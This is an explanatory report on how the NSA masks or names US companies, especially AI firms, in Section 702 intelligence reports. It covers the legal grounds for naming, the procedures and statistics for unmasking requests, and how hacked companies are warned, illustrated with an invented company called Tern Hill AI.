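Feldman, in *The Collection Fallacy* (2026), writes that analysts increasingly use language models in classified settings, including to process raw collection. He distinguishes models that look up documents in an outside database from models that an agency has trained further on its own data. The query rules fit the first kind fairly well, because the system can record which messages it retrieves. A model trained on agency data does not store messages as separate records, although it can memorise passages. Under interim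 guidance that ODNI issued in November 2024, agencies must still apply their query and retention rules when they train a model on protected information about Americans. Feldman argues that these rules make no sense for such a model and will discourage agencies from building their own. For a company, though, the guidance has some merit, because a model trained on a stolen file might repeat part of it in answer to an unrelated question, and there would be no record in the search log of anyone looking for the company.

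## When reports hide a company's name and when they give it

If an analyst decides that the fund manager's message is worth reporting, the NSA usually masks the American AI company's name in the report with a generic phrase. ODNI gives "a named U.S. company", "an identified U.S. person" and "a U.S. person email address" as examples. "Named" here means that the NSA knows the name but has left it out.

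### The legal rule and the NSA's policy

A mask can result from a legal rule or from the NSA's own policy, and someone reading the report usually can't tell which.

The legal rule comes from FISA's definition of minimization procedures, which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court quoted in its 2025 opinion. Agencies may not share non-public information in a way that identifies a US person without that person's consent, except in three situations:

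- the reader needs the identity to understand foreign intelligence information or assess its importance
- the information is itself foreign intelligence information about one of the threats in the first part of FISA's definition, such as terrorism, sabotage or spying
- the information is evidence of a crime, and the agency is sharing it for law enforcement purposes.

The second exception does not include the other part of the definition, which covers information about a foreign power that bears on defence or foreign affairs. A foreign spy service's plan to place an agent inside an AI company could therefore be enough to justify naming the company. If a state fund planned to hire openly from the same company, the NSA would need to show that its readers could not understand the plan, or judge its importance, without the name.

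Section 8 of the NSA minimization procedures sets out how analysts apply this when they write reports. They may report information about a US person if they replace the name with a generic term so that the information "cannot reasonably be connected with an identifiable United States person". To give the name, the recipient must need it for official duties, and at least one ground on a list must apply. Unless the company consents or the information is public, one of the three statutory exceptions must also apply.

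According to ODNI, the NSA generally masks identities, and may do so even when one of the grounds would allow the name. An informal NSA guide from around 1998 already told staff that the identities of private American entities "must be rendered generically", and that any American identity, "even if allowed", should appear only when readers needed it to understand or assess the intelligence.

The Justice Department and ODNI check the NSA's reports against the minimization procedures. Where the procedures allow a company to be named, the NSA can still choose to mask the name. If it decided to name more companies, nothing in the published procedures would require it to ask the surveillance court first. A reader of an NSA report who wants a masked name can request it under a separate policy, NSA's *Handling of Requests for Release of U.S. Identities* (2019).

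### The grounds for naming a company

The first ground is that the company has consented or the information is already public. The procedures treat information as public if a person could obtain it on request, find it in public sources or casually observe it. The information itself must meet this test, however well known the company is. If the fund manager had copied a sentence from the AI company's website, the NSA could name the company when reporting that sentence. It could not use this ground to reveal where the fund wants to recruit, because the fund has not announced that. Leaked details of an unreleased model would probably count as public once a newspaper published them, even if the company had tried to keep them secret.

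The most flexible ground for giving a name is that readers need it to understand the intelligence or assess its importance. The procedures give the example of a senior official in the executive branch. A report that a foreign government plans to mislead "a named U.S. person" means little to someone who doesn't know that the person is the Secretary of State. Similarly, if a foreign government planned to give one American AI company exclusive access to its citizens' health records, American diplomats negotiating over those records would need to know which company it was. This ground doesn't cover a name that would only make the report more interesting.

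The NSA may also name a company that "may be the target of intelligence activities of a foreign power". The word "may" sets a low threshold, so the agency does not need proof of a break-in. If a spy service had sent its hackers a list of AI companies, that would be enough to name the companies on it. The fund manager's plan is a weaker case for naming a company, because an ordinary job offer is not an intelligence activity.

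Older guidance on threats was stricter about timing. SIDtoday's *Disseminating the Identity of a U.S. Person When an Imminent Threat Exists* (2005), an article in an internal NSA newsletter leaked by Edward Snowden, covered when units could name Americans in physical danger, and defined an imminent threat as one within 24 hours. A unit could name the Marriott hotel in Jakarta if a terrorist planned to bomb it "within the next few days", because the attack might come at any time. It could not name the fictional Super Widget Company in Riyadh if extremists planned to bomb it in two weeks. The article covered only what units could approve themselves, so someone more senior might still have approved naming the company. The current ground for naming targets of foreign intelligence activities has no deadline, so a plan to hack an AI company next month could qualify.

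A report can also name a corporation that may be "owned or controlled directly or indirectly by a foreign power". This would include an American start-up that a foreign ministry secretly controlled through shell companies, but not a leading lab in which a foreign state fund held 3 percent of the shares, unless the fund had another way to control it.

A report may also give the name when readers need it to understand or assess a weakness in a communications system or network. This ground is not limited to government systems, unlike the similar condition for keeping domestic messages. Suppose a hacker tells a colleague that an AI company's login page accepts expired passwords. The flaw exists only in that company's network, so readers can't assess it without knowing which company it is. If the hacker is instead using a flaw in software that thousands of companies run, the report can describe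 the software and leave out the company's name.

Evidence of a crime can justify naming a company, even if the company is the victim, but only in a report that serves a law enforcement purpose. If the NSA had collected Leon Ding's document for investors, this ground would have allowed it to name Google to the FBI but not to trade negotiators.

The other grounds would rarely apply to an AI company, though some could apply to its employees. These grounds cover people who may be foreign agents, terrorists or foreign government officials, people who leak classified information, and information the NSA collected under a court order.

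The last item on the list is a restriction. The NSA may search Section 702 material to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States, which could include an engineer coming to work for an AI company. If the search turns up information about the company, a designated official must find in writing that it meets one of four conditions before anybody can share it. These match the conditions for keeping a domestic message, except that since 2025 significant foreign intelligence qualifies only if it is necessary to protect against international terrorism or the drug trade. Rumors about the company's next model would meet none of these conditions. According to the surveillance court's 2025 opinion, the NSA had never shared information about a US person under this provision.

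An analyst has to justify each name separately. A report might name an AI company because foreign hackers are trying to break into it, but mask the engineer whose password the hackers have obtained.

### Product names

Under the NSA procedures, referring to a product by its brand name or its manufacturer's name does not identify a US person, and neither does using a name descriptively, as in "Monroe Doctrine". The National Counterterrorism Center's 2024 procedures contain almost the same sentence.

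Suppose a foreign ministry official writes that the ministry uses ChatGPT to summarise cables from its embassies. The NSA can keep the word "ChatGPT" in its report, because the information concerns the ministry's working habits. It could also write "an OpenAI chatbot". Either phrase might help a reader who wants to know which American company's servers process the ministry's documents.

Now suppose the official writes that OpenAI has privately decided to withdraw ChatGPT from the country next spring. This describes the company's plans, so its name identifies a US person, and the NSA has to mask the name or find a ground for including it. Replacing "OpenAI" with "a named U.S. company" would not hide the company's identity if the report still said that the company was withdrawing ChatGPT.

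An analyst probably can't avoid the problem by writing only that ChatGPT will disappear from the country next spring. That sentence names a product and no company, but it reveals a company's private decision, and any reader can connect it with OpenAI, which report writers must prevent under section 8. The NSA's rules for searches prevent this workaround because they depend on what the analyst wants to find. The exception for reports has no such qualification, but it makes more sense to apply it to information about a product's users than to information about its maker's plans.

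Some names require particular care because they refer to both a company and its product. In "the ministry has banned Perplexity," the name refers to the American company's search tool, while in "the ministry is negotiating with Perplexity," it refers to the company itself. In other cases the exception applies but the company is still obvious. For example, a report that a Chinese developer has trained its model on Claude's answers describes how a foreign company used a product, but any informed reader will know that the developer copied Anthropic's model.

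### One message, two reports

The two reports below are invented, as is the company, Tern Hill AI. A real report would probably also name the fund and its country, because the masking rules protect only US persons. The masked version might read:

> In early April, a manager at a foreign state's investment fund told a colleague that the fund should hire a named U.S. person, a researcher at a named U.S. company. According to the manager, the company says its newest AI model does most of its research engineering.

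The version that names the company changes only a few words:

> In early April, a manager at a foreign state's investment fund told a colleague that the fund should hire a named U.S. person, a researcher at Tern Hill AI. According to the manager, Tern Hill says its newest AI model does most of the company's research engineering.

A Treasury official who follows foreign investment would learn from the masked report that the fund may be about to recruit an AI researcher and that one of its managers is taking an interest in automated research. But the official would not know whether the company was a leading lab or a start-up with twelve employees, and so could not easily judge how much the claim mattered. If another report a month later described the same fund's negotiations with "a named U.S. company", the official could not tell whether it was the same company.

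With the open report, the official could check whether the fund already owned shares in Tern Hill, whether Tern Hill worked for the Pentagon and whether it had made the same claim in public. But the report would also link Tern Hill by name to a second-hand boast, in a classified document the company could not see or correct.

On these facts, the NSA should issue the masked version. Readers can understand the manager's plan without the company's name, and nothing suggests spying or a crime. The answer would change if the fund were about to buy a controlling stake in Tern Hill and the official had to advise whether to block the purchase. It would also change if a foreign intelligence officer had suggested hiring the researcher.

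The analyst could also cut the second sentence from either version, because the guide from around 1998 told staff to focus on "the foreign perspective".

Masking protects a company's identity, but it can make the company's secrets easier to share. Suppose the NSA finds a stolen description of how an American lab trains its models. If a generic phrase is enough to hide which lab it is, the NSA can include the technical details without meeting any of the grounds for naming a company, though it would still need a foreign intelligence reason to report them. The lab might care less about being named in a classified report than about how many people could read its training method. Some of those readers could work for allied governments, since the NSA may also send such reports abroad under the same rules on identities.

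### When only a few companies fit

The phrase "a named U.S. company" could refer to any U.S. company. "A U.S. developer of frontier AI models" narrows it to a handful, and "a U.S. developer of frontier AI models that also owns several social networks" can only mean Meta. All three phrases leave out the name, but the last plainly fails the test in section 8.

The middle phrase is harder to judge because the procedures do not specify how many companies must fit a description, or whose knowledge determines whether a reader can "reasonably" connect it with one of them. If five companies fit, someone who knew nothing else would have a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly, and the NSA could argue that the report points to a group rather than to an identifiable company.

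But people who receive reports on AI tend to know the industry. If the report adds that the company is based in San Francisco and released a model in March, a specialist at the Commerce Department may identify it within seconds. The test should therefore depend on what the likely readers know, because otherwise a report could pass even if everyone who reads it can identify the company.

Public information makes it harder to hide a company's name. If Tern Hill had announced in a press release that its newest model did most of its research engineering, a reader who saw that claim in a report could identify the company by searching for it online. The reader would then know whose researcher the foreign fund wanted to hire, which was not public. The analyst might not think to hide the claim because it is public.

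Under Section 8, the NSA must either use a generic phrase that prevents readers from identifying the company or meet the conditions for giving its name. A description that fits only Meta therefore needs the same justification as the word "Meta". Without that justification, the analyst has to make the report vaguer, perhaps by writing "a U.S. technology company" and leaving out the date of the model's release. For some messages, this would remove everything worth reporting.

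The NSA has known about the problem for decades. In a guide from around 1998, it told staff to "avoid contextual identification of U.S. entities" but did not explain how to do so when an industry had only a few large companies.

A weak mask can also mislead. An official who reads that "a named U.S. company" has lost files to foreign hackers may assume it is the AI lab whose security problems were in the news last week. A wrong guess may lead the official to distrust a company the report is not about, and that company will have no chance to object. In a small industry, a reader who is not certain which company is meant should request the name or leave the question open.

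### Why more reports now give names

The NSA openly named at least one US person in 2,000 Section 702 reports in 2025, up from 1,243 two years earlier. ODNI publishes the first three rows of this table, and the last follows from them by subtraction:

| NSA reports containing Section 702 information and US person identities | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All such reports | 4,028 | 3,944 | 4,043 |
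| Reports with a masked identity | 3,099 | 2,807 | 2,423 |
| Reports with an openly named identity | 1,243 | 1,531 | 2,000 |
| Reports with both | 314 | 394 | 380 |

The second and third rows overlap because one report can mask some identities and name others. The invented report that named Tern Hill but masked its researcher would count once in each row. For 2025, the two rows add up to 4,423, which is 380 more than the total, so 380 reports must have contained both masked and named identities.

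Among NSA reports that referred to US persons, the share that openly identified at least one of them rose from 31 percent in 2023 to 49 percent in 2025. The total number of these reports hardly changed. The number that openly identified every US person they mentioned rose even faster, from 929 to 1,620.

ODNI does not explain the increase. A looser legal rule probably did not cause the 2025 rise, because the surveillance court described only one change to the grounds that year, and that change, on vetting travellers, made them stricter. The NSA may have decided to mask fewer of the names it was already allowed to give. The subjects of its reports may also have changed. For example, more reports on foreign hackers would probably contain more names of American victims, and the new certification on drugs may have produced more evidence of crimes. Any of these could have raised the figure without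 a deliberate change in how the NSA treats companies.

The figures do not show whether AI companies appear more often. ODNI counts people and companies together, and it counts reports rather than names, so a report that names one company adds as much to the third row as a report that names fifty. A report still counts as masked even if any specialist could identify the masked company. The figures also leave out FBI and CIA reports.

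Some of the names may not have come from Section 702. ODNI counts a report if it contains any Section 702 information and refers to a US person, even if the reference came from another source. If the NSA learned of the fund's plan under Section 702 but got the AI company's name from a call it had intercepted overseas under Executive Order 12333, the report would still count. The NSA cannot readily tell from its records which source supplied a particular name.

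## How readers ask for a masked name

An official who receives the masked report about the state investment fund can ask the NSA which company it concerns. Every US intelligence agency has to handle such requests under ODNI's *Requests for Identities of U.S. Persons in Disseminated Intelligence Reports* (Intelligence Community Policy Guidance 107.1). President Trump ordered the guidance on 9 January 2018, during a political dispute over unmasking, in the White House's *Procedures for Responding to Requests for Identities of United States Persons*. Dan Coats, then the Director of National Intelligence, signed it two days later. According to ODNI's *DNI Coats Establishes New Intelligence Community Policy on Requests for Identities*, the agencies had no common guidance on the subject before then.

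The guidance covers what agencies must write down and who must approve a release. It does not change the legal test for releasing a name.

### What the requester has to explain

Federal, state, local, tribal and territorial officials can make requests if they are authorized to read the report and have the right security clearance. A company cannot use the procedure to find out whether a report is about it, and neither can an allied government.

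The agency that issued the report has to record four things:

- the name or title of the person asking
- which report contains the masked identity
- the name or title of each person who will receive the identity
- a factual explanation of why each of those people needs it to do their job.

An official who wants the name for a whole office therefore has to explain why each person there needs it.

John Bash, a federal prosecutor, reviewed unmasking requests from the 2016 election period for the Attorney General. According to Bash (2020), *Requests for U.S. Person Identities in Intelligence Reports*, people requesting a name from the NSA fill in a web form with their credentials, the intelligence report's serial number, the recipients, the justification, and how soon they need an answer.

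### Who decides and who receives the name

Only the head of an agency, or someone to whom the head has delegated the power in writing, may approve a request. Rebecca Richards, who ran the NSA's civil liberties and privacy office, counted no more than 20 people in 12 positions at the agency who could do so (*Review of U.S. Person Privacy Protections in the Production and Dissemination*, 2017). Bash found that two NSA officials, one of them senior, had to agree to each release. If another agency supplied the information in the report, that agency must agree too.

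NSA staff check whether the justification meets the legal test, whether the request is as urgent as the requester claims, and whether any special restrictions apply. They may refuse if the justification is inadequate or if revealing the name would endanger an intelligence source or method. For example, if the fund manager had mentioned Tern Hill AI to only one colleague, a leak of the company's name could show the fund whose email the NSA was reading. Staff often settle minor problems with the requester by email. Bash noted that requests from lower-ranking officials, such as FBI agents, could take months.

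If the NSA approves the request, it emails the name to the requester with a warning that only the listed recipients may see it. Those recipients need the NSA's permission to share the name. Everyone else who has the report still sees "a named U.S. company".

Agencies must keep a record of each request, including those they refuse, for at least five years, with the name or title of the official who made the decision. The NSA keeps its records permanently, so an investigator could find out decades later who had asked about Tern Hill. The guidance does not require anyone to tell the company about a request.

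In an emergency, a designated official can release a name based on a spoken explanation, and the requester has five business days to supply the paperwork. Emergencies cover imminent danger to someone's life or safety, and urgent needs that pose "significant risks to important U.S. interests". If hackers were copying Tern Hill's files that night, an FBI agent could get the name by telephone. The same procedure is available under a much looser condition, whenever a delay "could negatively impact intelligence activities".

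### Differences at the CIA and FBI

The CIA's *Central Intelligence Agency Implementation of Intelligence Community Policy Guidance 107.1* contains a safeguard that the NSA's published policy lacks. CIA officers must not approve a request if they have "any doubt as to its legitimacy or propriety". They can ask the requester to clarify the request's purpose, and must refuse the request if the requester doesn't answer within a reasonable time. If a request seems unusual or particularly sensitive, or its purpose is neither clearly allowed nor clearly forbidden, the officer must refer it to more senior managers.

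At the FBI, the field office that issued a report used to handle requests about it. By 2020, according to Bash, the Directorate of Intelligence had taken over. It asks the field office whether releasing the name would harm an investigation, then applies the legal test, and the FBI director or a designee must approve the release. When the FBI refuses a request, it is usually because the field office objected. An office investigating a Tern Hill employee for theft might well object to telling another department where the employee works.

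The guidance gave agencies 90 days to write these procedures. The CIA adopted a regulation in 2018, but the NSA's published policy dates from May 2019 and the FBI's from 2020. The NSA and FBI may have used interim rules before then.

### The legal test

Under the NSA's rules, a request has to meet two conditions. The release must be consistent with the minimization procedures, usually because the reader needs the identity to understand foreign intelligence information or assess its importance. The reader must also need to know the identity to perform their official duties.

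The NSA can properly mask a name in a report and give it to a reader who asks a day later, because readers' needs differ. In Bash's example, an FBI agent investigating a cyberattack may need the victim's name when other readers of the same report do not. The NSA also tends to mask names it could lawfully include, a practice Bash calls "over-masking". This lets it send reports to more people, and it means that many later requests easily meet the test.

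The guidance applies regardless of the legal authority an agency used to collect the information, but the test can vary. For material outside FISA, the CIA may include or release an identity that the reader needs to "understand, assess, or act on" the intelligence. An official who understands a report but cannot do anything about it without the name could rely on the words "act on."

### Extra approvals for politicians but not for companies

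From election day until the inauguration, the guidance adds steps for unmasking members of a presidential transition team, the people who prepare a new administration to take office. The requester and the agency must each record whether they know or believe that the masked person belongs to the team. If either does, the agency's general counsel must agree to the release, and the agency must normally notify the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees within 14 days.

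Separate rules, known as the Gates procedures, protect members of Congress and their staff. ODNI's general counsel usually has to approve the release of their identities, and the Director of National Intelligence decides in sensitive cases, such as possible misconduct by a member.

Requests for a company's name require no comparable step. If Tern Hill's chief executive joined a president-elect's transition team, the general counsel would have to agree to a request for the executive's name but not to one for the company's. The CIA's rule on sensitive requests might cover a company in a dispute with the administration, but only if the officer handling the request recognized it as sensitive.

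Published documents show no change to the guidance in 2025 or the first half of 2026. ODNI described the same requirements in April 2026. In July, ODNI still listed the guidance among its policies, beside a notice that intelligence community policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction". The notice did not specifically mention the unmasking rules.

### Three requests for the same name

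Consider how the NSA should answer three officials who have all read the masked report about the fund.

The first official works on export controls at the Commerce Department. An American AI company has applied for a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre owned by the fund. The official writes that if the applicant is the company in the report, the fund may be using the deal to get close to the company's researchers as well as to acquire hardware, and that this could be a reason to refuse the licence or attach conditions.

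This is a strong request. It concerns the intentions of a foreign state's fund, and the official has a specific decision to make. The official cannot judge how much the hiring plan matters to the licence without knowing which company is involved. The NSA should probably release the company's name. It should keep the researcher's name masked, because the official has not explained why the decision depends on it.

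However, the official does not know whether Tern Hill is the applicant. The NSA can see the name and could ask which company has applied. If the applicant is a different company, the justification would no longer hold, and the NSA could tell the official, without naming Tern Hill, that the report does not concern the applicant. The published procedures neither describe such an answer nor rule it out.

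The same official would have a much weaker case without the licence application. A request that said only "I work on AI export controls, and the name would help me understand the report" would describe the official's job without explaining why the job requires the name.

The second official covers the fund's home country at the State Department and is only curious which American lab says its model does most of its research engineering. An honest request would fail both conditions. The official might instead write that the name is "necessary to assess the importance of the fund's interest in U.S. AI". That repeats the legal test without the facts that the guidance requires. A reviewer should ask what the official is working on and what would change if they knew the name. A CIA officer who was still unsure would have to refuse. The NSA's published policy leaves more to the reviewer's judgement,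 so a curious official who is good at writing justifications might succeed. The official's name would stay on the record, but this deters people only if they expect somebody to check it.

The third official is negotiating a Pentagon contract with Tern Hill and suspects that the report is about that company. If Tern Hill is about to lose an important researcher, the official might be able to push down the price. Negotiating contracts is an official duty, so the request appears to meet the second condition. It fails the first, because the official wants the name to gain a bargaining advantage, not to understand what the fund is planning. Richards also notes that every NSA report reminds readers that the information is for intelligence purposes only. If the official had guessed wrong, the NSA would be revealing another company's name, possibly a rival bidder's.

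The answer could change if the researcher were due to work on a classified system under the contract. A foreign state's attempt to recruit them would then raise a security question, and the Pentagon might need the company's name to assess it. But only a counterintelligence officer, whose job is to protect the department from foreign spies, would need the name. If the request listed both that officer and the negotiator, the NSA could approve it for the officer alone.

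### How many requests agencies approve

Agencies received at least 14,174 requests in 2025, about a third more than in 2023. ODNI's figures cover masked identities from all sources, including information collected outside FISA:

| Requests to all intelligence agencies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 10,693 | 12,613 | 14,174 |
| Approved in full or in part | 9,757 | 11,796 | 13,380 |
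| Denied in full | 290 | 300 | 239 |
| Withdrawn in full | 215 | 333 | 381 |
| Still pending | 431 | 184 | 174 |
| Approved, as a share of those received | 91.2% | 93.5% | 94.4% |

The 2025 column leaves out one agency, which ODNI does not name but plans to add next year. The missing agency is probably not the NSA. Bash found that the CIA and FBI granted far fewer requests than the NSA did, so the total would probably have fallen without the NSA's figures.

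A single request can ask for many identities from several reports. ODNI does not count an exact repeat from the same department or agency, but any change to the identities, reports or intended recipients makes it a new request. If the Commerce official asked for Tern Hill's name on Monday and asked again on Thursday with a colleague added as a recipient, ODNI would count two requests.

These rules make the approval rate look higher than it would if ODNI counted names. A request counts as denied only if the agency releases no names, so if an official asks for 50 names and the NSA releases one, ODNI counts an approval and the 49 refusals don't appear in the table. The number of identities released is a separate statistic, and a single report with thousands of names can account for most of it.

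ODNI publishes only combined totals of requests, which do not show how often each department asks or how many requests concern companies. Agencies must send the congressional intelligence committees totals for each requesting body, so the committees can see whether, for instance, the Commerce Department's requests have surged.

### What a high approval rate means

In 2025 the agencies approved 56 requests, at least in part, for every one they denied in full. This could mean that officials rarely make weak requests, or that reviewers are lenient.

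Even a strict reviewer would approve most requests if most of them were good, and there are reasons to expect they are. Over-masking makes many requests easy to justify. Requesters have to identify themselves and give a reason, which should deter some people who are only curious. Bash writes that many requests come from lower-ranking officials, such as FBI agents and analysts, and often concern crimes like terrorist plots and computer intrusions. An agent trying to warn the victim of an attack needs to know who the victim is.

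Officials may also withdraw or rewrite some weak requests before anyone formally refuses them, for example after a sceptical email from the NSA. But withdrawals are too rare to change the approval rate much. If every withdrawal in 2025 had been a refusal, the agencies would still have approved about 96 percent of the requests they resolved.

The best evidence of lenient review comes from the staff who prepared the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary that the president and other senior officials receive. Until March 2017, these briefers could ask for masked names before a briefing in case the official wanted them. Several told Bash that they routinely requested every masked name in the reports they planned to use, apart from those covered by the Gates procedures. They typically gave a stock one-sentence justification, that they needed the name for a particular official's morning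 briefing. The NSA rarely refused and sometimes answered within minutes.

A stock sentence about a briefing does not explain why the official needs the name. Many of these releases may have met the legal test anyway, but the NSA could hardly have established that from the justification. Reviewers therefore approved poorly explained requests, at least when they came from people serving the most senior readers. The director of the unit that produces the brief then told the staff to stop asking in advance. Bash thought the ban was unnecessary to protect privacy and worried that it could slow urgent decisions. The 2018 guidance requires a factual explanation for each recipient, which should also have made stock sentences harder to use, but the published figures do not show whether reviewers now enforce it.

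Richards examined NSA reports from June 2017, along with the related unmasking requests and justifications, and found no intentional violations. The Justice Department checks a random sample of disclosures under Title I and Section 702 each year, and Bash writes that its reviews had not found a significant number of intentional violations at the NSA, CIA or FBI. These findings are evidence against widespread deliberate abuse, but they do not show how often reviewers accepted weak justifications in good faith, which is the more likely failing. The company cannot challenge a justification because it does not know that anyone has asked for its name.

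Over-masking probably accounts for much of the high approval rate, but the briefers' experience is a good reason not to treat the rate as proof of careful review. The 94 percent rate also doesn't give the odds for any particular request, such as the curious State Department official's request for Tern Hill's name, because it covers a pool that included FBI agents looking for victims of hacking. An outside auditor with the right clearance could measure how strict the reviewers are by reading a random sample of approved justifications, without seeing who wrote them, and counting how many met the test.

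## Releasing names to warn companies under attack

The largest known releases of masked names concern organisations that foreign hackers attacked or planned to attack. An NSA report on a hacking campaign may list hundreds of them. The NSA can mask the whole list by replacing each name with a phrase such as "a named U.S. company", so an agency that wants to warn the victims has to ask for the names.

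### One report behind each peak

At other agencies' request, the NSA unmasked 31,330 US identities from Section 702 reports in 2023, 12,873 in 2024 and 24,487 in 2025. ODNI attributes each of the jumps in 2023 and 2025 to a single report about foreign hackers' attempts to compromise critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure cyberattacks pushed NSA to unmask thousands of U.S. identities* (2024) quotes ODNI as saying that the identities in the 2023 report were "not those of individual people" but of organisations. ODNI's account of the 2025 report does not specify whether the identities belonged to people or organisations.

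Officials gave a similar explanation for an earlier peak. *NSA 'unmasking' of US identities picked up through FISA spikes, report says* (Kingston and Ferran, 2019) put the 2018 unmasking total at over 16,000, nearly double the previous year's. Alex Joel, then ODNI's civil liberties chief, told Kingston and Ferran that a few reports that year had contained many masked identifiers of hacking victims.

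The explanation for 2023 fits the other official figures. Between 2023 and 2024, unmasking requests to all agencies rose by 18 percent, while the number of identities the NSA released fell by 59 percent. A long list of victims, released in response to one or a few requests in 2023, would account for the difference. If officials had just become less curious about Americans, requests should have fallen too.

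If 2024 was an ordinary year, a rough estimate is that one report added about 18,500 identities in 2023 (59 percent of that year's total) and another added about 11,600 in 2025 (47 percent). ODNI has not named any of the organisations, so nobody outside the government can tell whether an AI company was among them.

### Why the count reveals little about scrutiny

The NSA's definition of an "identity" includes names, unique titles, addresses and other personal identifiers. Joel said the total reflects each time the NSA releases a piece of identifying information, so it can count one company many times.

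Suppose a report lists 40 power companies that hackers have attacked, with each company's name and 249 of its internet addresses. Each name and each address counts as one identity, so if the FBI asks for everything, the NSA releases 40 × 250 = 10,000 identities. If the NSA then gives the same list to a second agency, the count could reach 20,000 for the same 40 companies.

Now suppose 100 officials each ask for the name of a different company whose private business plans appear in a report, and the NSA releases 100 identities. These requests expose two and a half times as many companies to scrutiny as the FBI's request did, and the scrutiny is probably less welcome, but they add only one percent as much to the published total. The total could therefore fall in a year when officials looked into far more companies.

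### From a classified report to a telephone call

Suppose the NSA reads a message in which a foreign state's hacker sends a colleague the passwords of twelve employees at Tern Hill AI, the invented company in the earlier examples. The hacker says they will use them next week. The NSA could name Tern Hill in its report because the company may be the target of a foreign power's intelligence activities. If the NSA masks the name, someone at the FBI, which leads federal investigations of computer intrusions, has to notice the report and ask for the name.

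Getting the name doesn't entitle the FBI to pass on the report, which is classified, so the FBI and NSA have to agree on what the FBI can tell Tern Hill. They can write an unclassified version that leaves out how the government knows, perhaps just a list of the twelve accounts and advice to reset the passwords. Or they can brief a Tern Hill employee who has a security clearance.

The rules provide for such warnings. In 2013 President Obama ordered agencies to produce unclassified reports identifying the specific targets of cyber threats, and to set up a process for sending the reports to those targets quickly. Under earlier published versions of its minimization procedures, the FBI could give Section 702 information to private organisations that hackers had attacked or might attack, if the information could help stop the attack. Staff had to leave out Americans' identities where practicable.

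An FBI agent or an official from CISA, the civilian cyber agency, then contacts the company. The agent might first run a protective query to see what else the hackers have tried. The best warning gives the company something it can check immediately. A warning that a foreign government is interested in Tern Hill's models would apply equally to every leading lab and give the company's engineers nothing to do.

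### Where a warning can stall

The first obstacle is that someone has to ask for the name. An FBI analyst may not ask, because they assume another office has already warned "a named U.S. company" or because they do not realise that the attack in the report is still under way.

Secrecy is the hardest obstacle to remove. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that agencies can already share threat intelligence with AI companies but may hold some back to protect sources and methods. If only two hackers knew which passwords they had stolen, resetting just those twelve accounts would suggest to them that somebody had read their messages, so the NSA might want to delay the warning. It would be better for Tern Hill to reset every employee's password, which would protect the company without singling out the stolen ones.

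Briefing a cleared employee may do little good if that person cannot pass the warning on. Tern Hill's only cleared executive, for example, might learn that a particular server is at risk but be unable to tell the engineers who run it. The executive would need permission to give them at least an instruction, such as to disconnect the server.

The company also has to believe the caller. In September 2015 an FBI agent called the Democratic National Committee to warn it about Russian hackers. The New York Times later reported that the technician who took the call was not sure the caller worked for the FBI, and that the hackers stayed in the network for months. An AI company can reduce this risk by agreeing with the FBI in advance on who will call whom.

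The agencies have no general duty to overcome these obstacles. A 2015 directive requires them, with some exceptions, to warn people of impending killings, serious injuries and kidnappings, but it does not cover stolen files. So officials can decide that protecting a source matters more than protecting Tern Hill's training methods, and the company may never find out.

### What the government has set up

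The NSA has had an office for this kind of work, the Artificial Intelligence Security Center, since 2023. When General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the center, he said its work would include "leveraging foreign intelligence insights", according to The Record's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*. An NSA official later told The Washington Times (2024) that the agency was forming a few partnerships with key AI companies.

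Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that President Trump ordered departments in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and the NSA now calls the centre the *Super Intelligence Security Center* on its web page. There the NSA promises "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry, but it describes the centre's purpose as promoting secure AI in national security systems and among defence contractors. That purpose clearly fits a lab that sells to the Pentagon, but less so a lab with no defence work, even if foreign spies want its models just as much.

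President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated 5 June, goes further. It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies through the NSA's centre. The agencies may, but need not, include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet employees, testing systems by attacking them, and technical support like that given to defence contractors. The deadline was 3 October, and the agencies have not publicly shown that they met it.

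The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, such as the rule that no company may be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for threat intelligence sharing. So a lab in a dispute with the administration may need an exception to keep a contract through which it receives warnings, though the memorandum doesn't stop the FBI from calling to warn it.

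Several other 2026 measures mainly address flaws in software. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, describes a planned Treasury clearinghouse that would help find software flaws and decide which to fix first. These arrangements would help Tern Hill if hackers were exploiting a flaw in software that thousands of companies use, but they are not designed to tell it that a foreign spy has its employees' passwords.

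An information-sharing centre for AI would come closer. Trump's AI Action Plan called for one to circulate intelligence about threats to AI security. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, as saying the administration wanted to "get that relationship right", which suggests it was still working out the details.

AI developers already have some channels for sharing threat information. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Chris Meserole (2026), who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee that many developers have voluntary arrangements with the government. He also said that the industry body's six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have all agreed to share threat information with one another. If the FBI warned Google about a group of hackers, Google could alert Anthropic, provided the warning was unclassified and the FBI had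 not restricted its use.

Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows companies to share, and on whether information they give the government might become public. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some of these legal risks, but EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) noted in mid-November that the act was close to expiring. Without it, agencies could still warn companies, but those companies might hesitate to report back what they found, and the FBI may need that information to identify the next victim.

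### Whether the agencies do enough

Critics want a permanent system to replace arrangements that depend on personal contacts and goodwill. In her War on the Rocks article *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues that knowledge of how hostile groups try to acquire and use dangerous AI capabilities remains "locked behind highly classified walls". She calls for a centre where government and AI companies could exchange this information, and says the two-way classified channel it would need is missing. In *After Mythos*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) recommends that ODNI build channels at suitable classification levels to get timely threat information to industry.

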